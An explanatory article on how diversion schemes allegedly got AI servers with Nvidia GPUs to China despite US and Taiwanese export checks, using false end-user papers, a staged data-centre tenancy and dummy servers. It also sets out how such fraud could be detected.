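# Forged export papers and dummy servers: how fraud defeats checks on advanced computing exports, and how it is detected

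## What is checked before a restricted AI server may be sold and shipped?

An AI server is a computer that combines several advanced graphics processors (GPUs) to train and run AI models. In the cases described below, the GPUs come from the American company Nvidia. Manufacturers such as Super Micro Computer, also American, build them into servers, which data centres install by the thousand. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful GPUs to China, arguing that they would help China modernise its military, gather intelligence and run surveillance. Officials cannot follow every shipment to its destination, so they and the manufacturers rely on papers that buyers sign, permits that agencies grant, and visits to the places where the servers should be.

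In 2025 and 2026, prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan charged several groups of people with evading those checks to send AI servers or GPUs to China. This is usually called diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a destination or user other than the declared one. In a New York case that the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that servers worth at least $510 million went to China over a few weeks in spring 2025.

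Much of what the public knows about these schemes comes from indictments. An indictment is a formal accusation that prosecutors must still prove in court, and the law presumes the defendants innocent until a court finds otherwise. A US criminal complaint comes earlier and rests on an investigator's sworn account. In a *Criminal Complaint* filed in Texas over smuggled GPUs, Tyler Fox (2025) told the judge that he meant only to show probable cause and had left out much of what he knew.

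### Which chips need a licence, and where

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer in a given country. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, grants or refuses licences after consulting other agencies. It also investigates violations, and Fox is one of its agents.

BIS restricts chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. According to Fox, the rule covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per unit of area is high enough. Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200 need a licence for export to China, and so do the circuit boards and servers that contain them. After the first controls in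 2022, Nvidia developed new GPUs for the Chinese market, and BIS extended the controls to those in November 2023.

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on where the server is going and who owns the buyer. Until November 2026, the controls generally covered goods bound for China (including Hong Kong) or Macau, and goods for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent there, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The ownership test dates from 17 November 2023, and BIS restated it in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which says a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad needs a licence just as its parent does. But a Taiwanese company could order servers for a data centre in Taiwan, or a Thai company for one in Thailand, without US government approval. In January 2025 BIS issued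 the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme meant to change this, but in May 2025, under a new administration and after protests from industry and allied governments, it announced that it would not enforce the rule, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

US export law continues to apply to goods after they leave the United States. Congress gave the president authority over shipments from one foreign country to another and over transfers within a country, whether Americans or foreigners carry them out. A server that reached Thailand lawfully without a licence therefore still needed one to travel on to Shanghai. This difference made it attractive to move goods through a third country on the way to their real destination, a practice called transshipment. At the time of sale, an honest Thai order looks the same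 as a dishonest one, because they differ in the buyer's intention, which the exporter knows mainly from the buyer's own papers. Since 19 November 2026 BIS has also required a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, under its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), but the shipments in the New York, Texas and Taiwanese cases all came earlier.

Since 15 January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed applications to export chips of the H200's class from the United States to China case by case. Previously, it presumed refusal. The class covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Applicants must certify, among other things, that the exports will not delay orders from American customers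 and that sales to China will not exceed half of the US volume. They must also describe the buyer's physical security and its screening of remote users. The presumption of refusal still applies to chips above either limit, and to re-exports of any chip to China from third countries.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to the Financial Express article *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), which cites Reuters. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November, its interim chief executive told analysts that the company was no longer shipping them, but gave no reason. About 600,000 H200s were then in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, since Beijing also restricts the imports. Nvidia had also lobbied to sell China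 its newer Blackwell chips, but the administration never agreed, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The B300, the GPU in the Taiwanese case, is a Blackwell chip.

### One server from order to installation

Suppose a company in Taiwan orders servers with B300 GPUs and declares that it will run them there. The order goes through the following checks, roughly in this sequence.

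The manufacturer must approve the buyer. Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary sells its B300 systems only to a whitelist of companies it has approved for restricted products, Tom's Hardware reported in *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, drawing on an account of the indictment in the Taiwanese paper Digitimes. Sales and compliance staff decide from company records and the order itself. Prosecutors in Keelung, who brought the Taiwanese case, wrote that any Nvidia sale of high-end AI servers also goes through a strict review, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Nvidia still relies on the manufacturers, however. It sells mainly to "well-known partners" who help it ensure that sales comply with US rules, a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager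 after chip smuggling probe*.

Next the buyer signs an end-user statement. It names the end user, meaning the person or organisation that will actually operate the servers, and declares where the servers will be located and what they will be used for. Super Micro's Taiwanese buyers also promise in the statement not to re-export the GPUs or sell them to sanctioned parties. The manufacturer's compliance staff read the statement. It contains only the buyer's own claims, but the declared user and country also determine whether the sale needs a US licence.

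For large orders, company staff inspect the site where the servers are to go. The threshold is more than eight servers according to the Associated Press, and eight or more according to Tom's Hardware. In the Taiwanese case the visit came before delivery, so the inspectors could check the room, racks, power supply and network connection, but not the customer's servers. A manufacturer can also visit after delivery. The one in the New York case audited its Southeast Asian customer's storage sites in August 2025. An auditor on such a visit sees boxes, labels and machines, though the machines may be dummies.

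The exporter then decides on its own, based on the chip, the destination and the buyer, whether the rules require a licence or permit. If it decides they don't, no licensing official reviews the sale. If they do, the exporter applies through BIS's electronic system, and officials from BIS and other agencies judge the application and its attachments. This review relies on documents alone, except for H200-class sales to China, where an independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample from every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory, not the exporter, picks the sample, and it may not have a Chinese owner or a stake in any party to the deal. This is the only check before shipment that requires anyone to run the hardware, and it confirms the chip's performance but not where the chip will end up.

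Taiwan issues its own permit for strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC) under Taiwanese trade law. AFP explained in The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026) that sending a restricted American chip to China in breach of US controls is not in itself a crime in Taiwan. The Keelung prosecutors therefore charged eight people with forging documents and breach of trust, and three with embezzlement. They have not accused Nvidia or Super Micro as companies.

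When a server is exported from the United States, the exporter, or a freight forwarder on its behalf, must file a customs declaration in an electronic system run by US Customs and Border Protection. This applies to every export worth $2,500 or more, and to cheaper goods that need a licence. Knowingly filing false information is a federal crime. Customs officers see the declared description, value, destination and recipient, and they can open the crate. They are the first people outside the trade who can compare the paperwork with the machine. The people who move the crate may know less. A representative of the American logistics company in the Texas case told agents that its orders typically gave the number of pallets, their weight and their dimensions. When a server leaves Taiwan or Malaysia for China, the declaration goes to Taiwanese or Malaysian customs officers, who enforce their own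 country's law.

Last, government officers may make an end-use check, a visit to confirm the buyer and the location of the goods, before or after shipment. After delivery they can inspect the site and the machines together, so in principle this is the fullest check of the six. It depends on the host country's cooperation. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that his government can facilitate American checks on companies there and recalled no obligation to enforce other countries' controls, according to *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, an article on the news aggregator Head Topics. The article also mentions an on-site check in June 2025 at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. Officers also need to know where the servers are, and an invoice address is a poor guide to this. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's reported revenue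 from chip sales, but only about 1 percent of the chips were in use there, since most went straight from the factory to somewhere else.

### Four kinds of fraud

These checks fail in different ways. It helps to distinguish four kinds of fraud, because a test that exposes one can be useless against another.

A counterfeit permit is one that no agency issued, or that somebody altered after the agency issued it. Exposing it requires somebody to check with the agency, but one enquiry is enough because the permit will not match the agency's records.

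Asking the agency whether it issued a permit does not expose a genuine permit that an exporter obtained with false facts, because the agency will correctly confirm that it did. The exporter misnamed the user or invented the site in the application, and an officer has to check those facts independently to find the fraud. The last 56 servers in the Taiwanese case show how this is alleged to work. Customs officers noticed irregularities and stopped the shipment, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Taiwan indicts nine over alleged illegal export of AI servers to China* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the defendants then applied for an SHTC permit with fabricated material. The servers never left Taiwan.

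If an exporter falsely states that no licence is needed, the licensing agency never reviews the sale. According to Fox, the smugglers in the Texas case bought Nvidia GPUs through intermediaries and pretended that the customers were in the United States, Taiwan or Thailand, where no licence was required. The export filings described the GPUs as "adapters" and "contactor controllers". With no licence application to examine, an official might notice something only in the customs entry or the crate. A false end-user statement can also avoid review, even if the goods are described correctly. If a company in a country that needs no licence falsely declares itself the end user, a sale to China appears on paper to need no approval.

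False evidence that the goods are where they should be comes later, after the server has left the seller. It is meant to deceive visiting inspectors, either the manufacturer's auditors or government officers, and it is physical, such as the dummy servers (non-working replicas) described in the New York indictment. By then, all the documents in the file may be consistent with one another. The prosecutors in that case allege two of the four frauds, one after the other. They say false records presented the Southeast Asian company as the end user so that the manufacturer would release the servers, and that replicas stood in the warehouse when auditors later came to see the servers.

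## How do false end-user papers get a restricted server released?

The simplest way past the checks is a false end-user statement in the name of a company in a country to which the servers can be exported without a licence. This requires no forged permit or staged warehouse. The servers travel under their true description to the address on the papers, and the only false entry in the documents may be the one naming who will use them.

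Prosecutors in Los Angeles describe a similar scheme in their case against Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer Inc. in City of Industry, California. They allege in the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) that he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China. A grand jury indicted him on 29 September 2026, and agents arrested him two days later. He faces one count each of conspiracy to violate export controls, outbound smuggling and conspiracy to launder money.

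### From a compliance form to Kuala Lumpur

According to the long version of the department's announcement in Townhall's *San Gabriel Valley Tech Executive Arrested on Charges of Smuggling* (2026), Lui emailed an alleged co-conspirator in January 2024 that a Malaysian transshipment company wanted to buy 70 servers with restricted GPUs. He attached an export compliance form indicating that the company knew of the US laws restricting the sale, transshipment and export of those servers.

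Such a form can be true, because a company that means to send servers to China may know the law well. The form gives the seller a record that the buyer knew the rules, but it isn't evidence that the buyer will follow them. It matters more later in court, where it helps prosecutors argue that the people involved understood what they were doing. Prosecutors don't say in the announcement whether a manufacturer ever saw this particular form. They separately allege that Lui and his co-conspirators gave US manufacturers false documents that misrepresented the servers as going to permissible end users in places that required no licence.

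Later that month Lui submitted a purchase order to an American manufacturer for 27 of the servers, at about $7,614,000, or $282,000 each. The servers contained Nvidia H100 chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), and they went from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list identified 27 servers with export-controlled GPUs. That was accurate as far as prosecutors say, so a customs officer who opened the crates would have found no discrepancy. On the prosecutors' account, Lui did not need to disguise the goods the way the accused smugglers in the Texas case allegedly did, because an H100 server needed no licence for Malaysia in 2024.

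In March 2024, about two months after the order, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer based in China. The email contradicts the papers more directly than anything else in the public account of the case. Prosecutors don't explain in the announcement why the sender told the official this, or what the official did about it. The arrest came two and a half years later.

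From January to October 2024, prosecutors say, two shipping companies in Malaysia paid Earthmade over $176 million, far more than the one order was worth. If all of that money went on servers of this kind, at $282,000 each, it would have paid for more than 600.

On the evidence now public, the Lui case is about false papers and transshipment, though some coverage of the arrest left the impression that he had also shown fake servers to inspectors. IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026) quoted John Eisenberg, the assistant attorney general for national security, on "staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors". That quotation very probably belongs to a different case, because the U.S. Department of Justice had used the same words in March 2026 when it announced the New York charges. The department edited its announcement about Lui about ninety minutes after publishing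 it. The edited version carries a different statement from Eisenberg that doesn't mention dummies, and the transactions in its longer text involve no inspection. An early version probably reused the old quotation, which somebody then replaced.

In the announcement, an FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government, but the 27 servers are described elsewhere in it as going to "a China-based buyer". The charges don't depend on the difference, but the sale to the government is not established.

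The Los Angeles Times could not reach Lui and found no lawyer listed for him. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, asked Earthmade and Lui for comment and reached a recorded message. Prosecutors asked the court to hold Lui without bail because he might flee, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. The article also reports that, according to the charging papers, the alleged conspiracy continued until at least mid-August, well past the shipments of 2023 and 2024. Nvidia said that smuggling was "a losing proposition" and that its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions.

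### What a seller could have found out

A manufacturer that checked Earthmade's business history would probably have found nothing suspicious, because the company sold the kind of equipment it was ordering. Kovar found that its website offers a wide range of Super Micro servers and one Dell model, and that the company appears to resell Nvidia products too. (The Justice Department has not said which company made the servers Earthmade ordered.) The price would not have stood out either, since another American dealer was negotiating that month for similar equipment at about $266,000 a server.

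The weak point was one step further down the chain, in Malaysia. Prosecutors call the company that wanted the 70 servers a transshipment company, and a business that moves freight between countries has no obvious use for them. Seventy servers need a hall with racks, cooling and a heavy power supply. An end user who has those things can give an address, an electricity contract and the name of someone who will run the machines. Prosecutors have not published the papers shown to manufacturers, which may have named a more plausible company as end user, but the same questions would have applied to that company.

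The payments also matched the declared destination. The $176 million came from Malaysia, so a bank clerk looking for transfers from China would have seen nothing odd. But the payers were two shipping companies, and their paying for hundreds of AI servers ought to raise the question of whose money it was. The manufacturer probably saw none of this, because its customer was Earthmade, a Californian company, which presumably paid the bill.

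## How did 130 servers pass a site inspection in Taiwan?

Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese company that sells servers, had an address in a working data centre and a manager there who would vouch for it, which a Malaysian freight company would have struggled to provide. In September 2025 it declared that it would install 130 servers with B300 GPUs at that address. Staff from Nvidia and Super Micro inspected the site, and Super Micro then agreed to sell all 130. Prosecutors in Keelung say that 74 of them ended up in China.

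The prosecutors announced their indictment on 24 August 2026. Some reports count eight defendants and others nine, because the ninth is charged only in a related case about money that allegedly disappeared from a distributor (Taipei Times, 2026). The fullest account of the case against the other eight is *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告*, from the Taiwanese newspaper group United Daily News (UDN). The companies' English names come from Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026).

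| Defendant | Position | Alleged part | Sentence sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang | Senior partner manager, Nvidia's Taiwan branch | Vouched for the site and asked Nvidia to approve the order | 5 years |
| Lin | Senior sales manager, Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary | Told Flying Tiger in advance how the review works | 5 years |
| Wang | Senior sales manager, same subsidiary | Found out about the resale and obtained a share | 5 years |
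| Lu | Chief executive, Albatron Technology, a Super Micro distributor | Bought the servers for Flying Tiger and advanced the money | Leniency, since he confessed |
| Tsai | Project manager, Chief Telecom, the data-centre company | Made it look as if Flying Tiger would run servers there | 3 years |
| Chen | President, Flying Tiger | Filled in the false end-user statement | 3 years |
| Wang | Head of Long Wins, a trading company | Brought in a second Chinese customer | 5 years |
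| Yu | Head of Chance See International, a customs agent | Exported the servers | 18 months |

The man who actually ran Flying Tiger, also surnamed Chen, had fled, and the authorities were still looking for him when the others were indicted.

### Onto the whitelist and past the money check

Prosecutors date the plan to February 2025. The two Chens thought they could resell high-end servers at a large profit, and with people prosecutors have not identified, they took control of a company in Japan to act as an intermediary between Flying Tiger and the eventual buyers. Flying Tiger also obtained a place on the whitelist, which the Chinese-language reports mostly describe as Nvidia's own, though Tom's Hardware had attributed it to Super Micro's subsidiary. How Flying Tiger got on the list is still unknown, and Focus Taiwan mentions only "undisclosed means". Nobody has explained what Nvidia looked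 at when it admitted the company, which is a serious gap in the public account.

A would-be buyer appeared in the summer, and according to UDN, the two Chens planned the export with Lin, Lu and Tsai from July 2025. Lin explained Super Micro's review procedure so that Flying Tiger could prepare the right papers beforehand. He also contacted Chang to get Flying Tiger an allocation of servers.

Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary, Nvidia's Taiwanese branch and both parent companies in California had to complete the review before a sale. The parents presumably had to rely on their Taiwanese staff for information about a Taiwanese customer. If so, the four approvals depended on a handful of people. Prosecutors accuse one person at each Taiwanese office of helping the buyer pass.

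Super Micro's subsidiary also checks where a customer's money comes from. Prosecutors say that Flying Tiger lacked the money for the order and that the payment came from a Chinese company. Lu had Flying Tiger buy through Albatron, which advanced the funds. Super Micro's paying customer was then a familiar distributor, much as Earthmade was for the American manufacturer in the Lui case, so the review of Flying Tiger's finances had nothing to find.

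On 8 September 2025 Chen, the president, filled in Super Micro's end-user statement. He named Flying Tiger as the end user and Taiwan as the country of installation, and wrote that the company was renting space at Chief Telecom. He also made the standard promise about sanctioned parties and accepted that US export law applied.

### The visit of 10 September

Orders of eight or more servers required a site inspection, and sales and technical staff from both Nvidia and Super Micro had to take part. Focus Taiwan, the English service of Taiwan's Central News Agency, gives the threshold as "more than eight", which is very probably a translation error. The agency's own Chinese report, *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026), uses the phrase *8 tai yishang*, which includes eight in Taiwanese legal usage. UDN's account of the indictment uses the same phrase.

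The inspection took place two days after Chen filled in the statement. Chang, Lin, Lu, one of the two Chens and Wang of Long Wins went to Chief Telecom with other employees of Nvidia's and Super Micro's Taiwanese offices. Prosecutors accuse all five men but say the other employees knew nothing of the plan. Wang's presence is odd because, according to UDN, he came into the deal only later, after the first buyer had failed to pay, and a trader has no obvious part in installing another company's machines. Either he knew the group earlier or he had some other reason to come. An inspector might have learned something useful by asking each visitor why he was there.

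Chief Telecom is a real business that rents out space for servers, and it is an affiliate of Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telephone company. Nobody needed to build a fake data centre or print a fake letterhead. Flying Tiger had no lease for the space it had declared, and prosecutors say it presented a price quotation from Chief Telecom as a lease.

A quotation records what a landlord would charge, and any company can get one without signing anything or intending to rent. A lease binds both sides, and for a data centre it normally sets out how much space and power the tenant may use. As far as prosecutors have said, the quotation was genuine, so Chief Telecom would have confirmed it if asked. Somebody needed to ask whether Flying Tiger had signed a contract and paid a deposit. The natural person to ask was probably Tsai, the project manager, who according to prosecutors was part of the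 scheme, so the question would have had to go to Chief Telecom's accounts department or to someone else there whom the customer had not suggested.

It is not clear what Flying Tiger had rented, if anything. UDN and 葉 (2026), in *輝達伺服器流入中國手法曝！機房、文件全造假 9人分工騙審查*, both say the rented area was too small. 葉 adds that it obviously lacked the rack space, power and network bandwidth for 130 servers. Focus Taiwan instead reports that Chief Telecom itself lacked the electricity and bandwidth. In Taiwan's CommonWealth magazine, 張's *輝達高階主管涉案* describes a room with no server racks at all. If that were literally true, it would be hard to believe that the uninvolved employees noticed nothing. 葉's version, in which there was some equipment but far too little, fits better with the prosecutors' claim that those employees were misled.

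### What 130 servers would have needed

A shortage of electricity is hard to see. The lights are on, other customers' machines are running, and the aisles would look much the same with ten times the supply. To notice the shortage, the visitors would have had to compare the power the servers needed with the power available.

Suppose that one server with eight B300 GPUs needs 14 kilowatts. That is a working assumption of the right order of magnitude, and it does not come from the indictment. The full order then needs

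130 × 14 kW = 1,820 kW,

or about 1.8 megawatts, before any cooling. Suppose also that the racks in the rented area had 8 kilowatts each, which would be reasonable for ordinary business servers. None of those racks could run even one of the machines, and the order as a whole would use up the supply of 228 racks. If the assumed power per server is twice too high, the order still needs 910 kilowatts, or the supply of 114 racks. UDN gives no figure for the power that Flying Tiger's area actually had, so the size of the shortfall remains unknown. But an inspector who had asked for that one number could have divided it by 14 and seen how many servers the room would run.

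An honest buyer could fail this test, because companies often rent a data centre in stages. Super Micro delivered these servers in stages too: two first, then 64, then another 64. At 14 kilowatts each, the first two need 28 kilowatts, the first 66 need 924, and all 130 need 1,820. So a room much too small for 130 servers in September 2025 could have been a sensible place to start if a contract committed Chief Telecom to supply the rest by certain dates, but the quotation did not bind anyone.

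A dishonest buyer could also pass the test by renting a hall that was big enough and then exporting the servers anyway, but that would cost far more than getting a quotation. On the prosecutors' account, the test would have been enough to stop this order.

### How the order got from Taiwan to California

The visitors at Chief Telecom could not release the servers on their own. Prosecutors say Chang emailed senior people at Nvidia that the verification was complete and asked them to approve the order. UDN's *營造假機房…高階AI伺服器非法轉賣 內神通外鬼撈6億* adds that he asked before the review had finished, which would have sped up the deal. He allegedly knew at the time that the lease was only a quotation. Nvidia's senior staff had not seen the room, and an email from their own manager after a joint visit with Super Micro would have looked like good evidence. Super Micro then agreed to sell.

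The allegation against Chang has changed since his arrest. When the court ordered his detention in July, UDN's *涉嫌助高階AI伺服器非法售往中國 全球AI伺服器霸主輝達張姓經理收押* reported investigators' allegation that he had issued a letter of consent during a check of the customer's eligibility, and so deceived government reviewers into approving the export. In UDN's account of the August indictment, he allegedly misled people who work for Nvidia, and the claim about government reviewers no longer appears. The earlier version probably came from an incomplete investigation, and he has to answer the later one in court.

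According to UDN, Super Micro's two accused managers, Lin and Wang, received sales bonuses for completing the order. Lin got more than NT$1 million (about $31,000) and Wang more than NT$2 million. Lu expected a bonus of NT$6 million from Albatron but got only about NT$160,000. UDN lists no gain for Chang. So two of the companies that the scheme allegedly deceived paid bonuses to people accused of helping it, because a big order had gone through. Prosecutors also allege that Ho, the ninth defendant and a friend of Lin's who runs an electronics company, wrote four false invoices for installing the servers, which let him, Lin and Lu steal about NT$39 million from Albatron.

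Wang, a sales manager with no investigative role, discovered the resale by following up an entry in Super Micro's internal system. UDN's *輝達、美超微爆內鬼！高階AI伺服器非法輸陸 8人起訴* reports that his friend, the other Wang, had a Chinese customer who was asking about servers. Wang searched the system, was surprised to see that Albatron had some, and from this learned that Lin was selling servers to China. He allegedly used this as leverage, and Lin, afraid of exposure, let Wang's side sell part of the allocation. If the allegation is true, Wang did not report the fraud because he wanted a share of the sales.

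### Where the servers went

Soon after the first two servers arrived, the scheme nearly failed for lack of a buyer. The original customer could not pay. Flying Tiger feared that it would lose its place on the whitelist if it didn't complete the order, according to UDN's reporting on the background, and Lu found it a customer in China. UDN's articles call this customer and the one that came through Long Wins A and B. After the second delivery Yu began to export the servers, all in 2026:

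| Date | Servers | Route to China | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | 16 | Direct | A |
| 30 January | 26 | Through Indonesia | B |
| 2 and 12 February | 24 | Through Indonesia | A |
| 11 April (leaving Japan) | 8 | Through Japan and Hong Kong | B |

UDN's two accounts differ over the second February shipment, which one of them dates to the 24th. Either way, 50 of the 74 servers went through Indonesia, and the Japanese company that the two Chens had allegedly lined up a year earlier handled only the last eight. It would have handled more, but customs officers stopped the other 56 of the 130 servers on their way to Japan.

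The first 66 servers had all left Taiwan by the end of February, less than six months after the inspection. The order of events in UDN's account suggests that Super Micro delivered the last 64 after that. If so, a second visit to Chief Telecom at the time of that delivery would have found the space for the first 66 empty, unless somebody had filled it with replicas. UDN mentions no second visit. Splitting the order into three deliveries gave the manufacturers two more chances to check, and both would have been better than the first because the customer would have had to show machines as well as a room.

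Prosecutors put Flying Tiger's illicit gain from the 74 servers at $21,205,531, or about $287,000 a server. Focus Taiwan calls this proceeds, while the agency's Chinese report calls it profit. Profit seems more likely, because Lui paid $282,000 each for servers with the older H100 chip in 2024, and a smuggled B300 server is unlikely to have sold in China for about the same price.

### What the defendants say

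The Keelung District Court has so far held preparatory hearings, at which judges establish what the two sides dispute. At the first, in October 2026, Chang said the charges rested on a misunderstanding of his job. According to UDN's *走私高階伺服器轉賣大陸案開庭 輝達經理喊冤：有一定程序非我說了算*, he told the court that there was a set procedure and that many decisions were not his alone. The judges wanted to know whether Nvidia had itself reviewed the matters raised in the indictment.

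Chang's description of the procedure fits the prosecutors' account, since four offices had to approve the sale. But it doesn't answer the main accusation, because prosecutors need not show that he decided alone if they can show that he gave false information to the people who did decide. His point about the division of work is stronger. The inspection was supposed to include technical staff, and judging whether a room has enough power is more naturally their job than a sales-partner manager's. If they also saw the quotation and the racks, his lawyers can ask why he should have been the one to object.

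He could have known that the site was too small without knowing of any link to China. An employee might let such an order through because the customer is pressing or because he expects it to rent more space later. That would be a serious failure at work, but it isn't smuggling. Prosecutors, however, allege that he concealed both Flying Tiger's lack of funds and the Chinese source of the payment. If they can prove that he concealed the source, the innocent explanation becomes much harder to believe.

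Nvidia has defended Chang. It told Bloomberg that it had investigated thoroughly and "found no indication that our employee knew of the alleged diversion effort", according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. Its representatives also told Taiwanese political officials that they disagreed with the charges, and the officials replied that they had no role in the proceedings. Nvidia's support is unusual because prosecutors count the company among the victims. They argue that the defendants damaged its reputation and share price, and led Taiwanese authorities to inspect every Nvidia export, which delayed deliveries. Nvidia's statement deserves some weight, since the company can see Chang's emails and the indictment concerns its own procedures. But Nvidia also has an interest in clearing him, and it did not say whether he knew that the site was inadequate.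 Prosecutors replied that Chang was the core figure in the release of the servers. Bloomberg was unable to reach him for comment, according to El Financiero's *Crisis en Nvidia se agrava* (2026).

Super Micro says it is not a target of the investigation and is cooperating with the authorities. Lu has confessed, and prosecutors have asked the court to treat him leniently. His confession gives them an account from inside the group, and he has a reason to help them.

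Tsai denied the charges at the second hearing, in November. He said that Chief Telecom was like a landlord and that customers in the industry commonly move their servers elsewhere, according to UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*. Both statements are plausible, since a data-centre company does not usually ask its tenants where their machines are going, and preparing quotations is ordinary work for a project manager. This would explain why he raised no alarm about servers that left Taiwan. It is a weaker defence against the allegation that he helped to stage a tenancy for the visitors in September, before there were any servers to move. On that allegation, the court will need to establish what he told the visitors about the quotation and the room, and whether he knew they would take the quotation for a lease and believe the room was for housing 130 servers.

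## How were dummy servers used to deceive inspectors?

In the New York case, prosecutors allege that the people behind the scheme filled a warehouse with non-working copies of servers that had already gone to China. They allegedly did this for the manufacturer's auditors and, four months later, for the U.S. Commerce Department. Both inspections came after delivery, when the customer should have had thousands of servers to show. Flying Tiger needed to show the people who visited Chief Telecom in September 2025 only a room, because they came before delivery.

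The manufacturer is Super Micro. Prosecutors call it only "the U.S. Manufacturer", but the company has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor. Prosecutors filed the indictment under seal on 17 March 2026 and the court unsealed it two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the charges. Payments for the servers passed through New York banks, which is presumably why a Manhattan court is hearing the case even though the company is in California and the warehouse is in Asia.

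Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro in 1993 and was a board member and its senior vice president for business development when agents arrested him. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who is not the Nvidia manager named Chang in the Keelung case, was the general manager of Super Micro's Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer". The indictment charged all three with conspiring to violate export control law, which carries up to 20 years in prison. It also charged them with conspiring to smuggle goods out of the United States and conspiring to defraud the government, which carry up to five years each.

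Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw denies the charges, and Steven Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea makes it much more likely that the central story is true. However, press reports of the plea list the counts he admitted but not which details he confirmed to the judge, so the details below are still allegations, especially those about the other two men.

### The customer in the middle

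Liaw and Steven Chang worked with brokers who had Chinese customers, and directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers bound for China as if for the company's own use, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The false records naming Company-1 as the end user allegedly came from the defendants and the company's executives.

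Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States. They went to its facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Company-1 had a shipping and logistics firm move the servers from Super Micro's boxes into unmarked ones and send them to China. Prosecutors don't say in which country the firm repackaged the servers, but their account places this after the delivery to Company-1, so it probably happened in Southeast Asia and not at Super Micro's site in Taiwan.

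The unmarked boxes hid the contents on the last leg of the trip. The repackaging probably also left Super Micro's own boxes behind, so the people staging the warehouse could use them for the dummy servers.

Prosecutors also have messages from encrypted apps in which the defendants, Company-1's executives, and the brokers allegedly discussed how many servers Company-1 should order, where in China to send them, and how to hide the plan from Super Micro's compliance team. If a jury accepts these messages, they will probably be stronger evidence than the dummy servers, because a message naming a Chinese destination before the order would show that Company-1 never intended to use the machines itself.

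The public papers in the case don't name Company-1 or the final buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the intermediary was a company in Thailand and that the servers went to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Alibaba denies receiving them.

### How much went to China

Almost every report of the case gives two sums. Company-1 paid Super Micro about $2.5 billion for servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Some reports say that the men diverted the full $2.5 billion worth of technology. Prosecutors do suggest that supplying China was Company-1's purpose throughout, but in their announcements they give a value for the diverted servers only for those few weeks.

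At the $282,000 that Greg Lui's company paid for an H100 server in 2024, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers. Company-1 was also ordering servers with the newer B200 chip, which cost more, and at $500,000 each the same money would buy about 1,000. In the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, an FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers", which looks too low at either price. The New York prosecutors' version of his statement has "significant quantities" instead.

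These weeks came just before 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule's licence requirements were due to take effect. Anyone shipping through the region had a reason to hurry, which may explain why so much was shipped in so short a time, though prosecutors don't mention the deadline in their announcements.

The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned in 2024 and 2025 came from Company-1. A customer of that size would have been hard to overlook, and the sales department had an obvious interest in keeping it.

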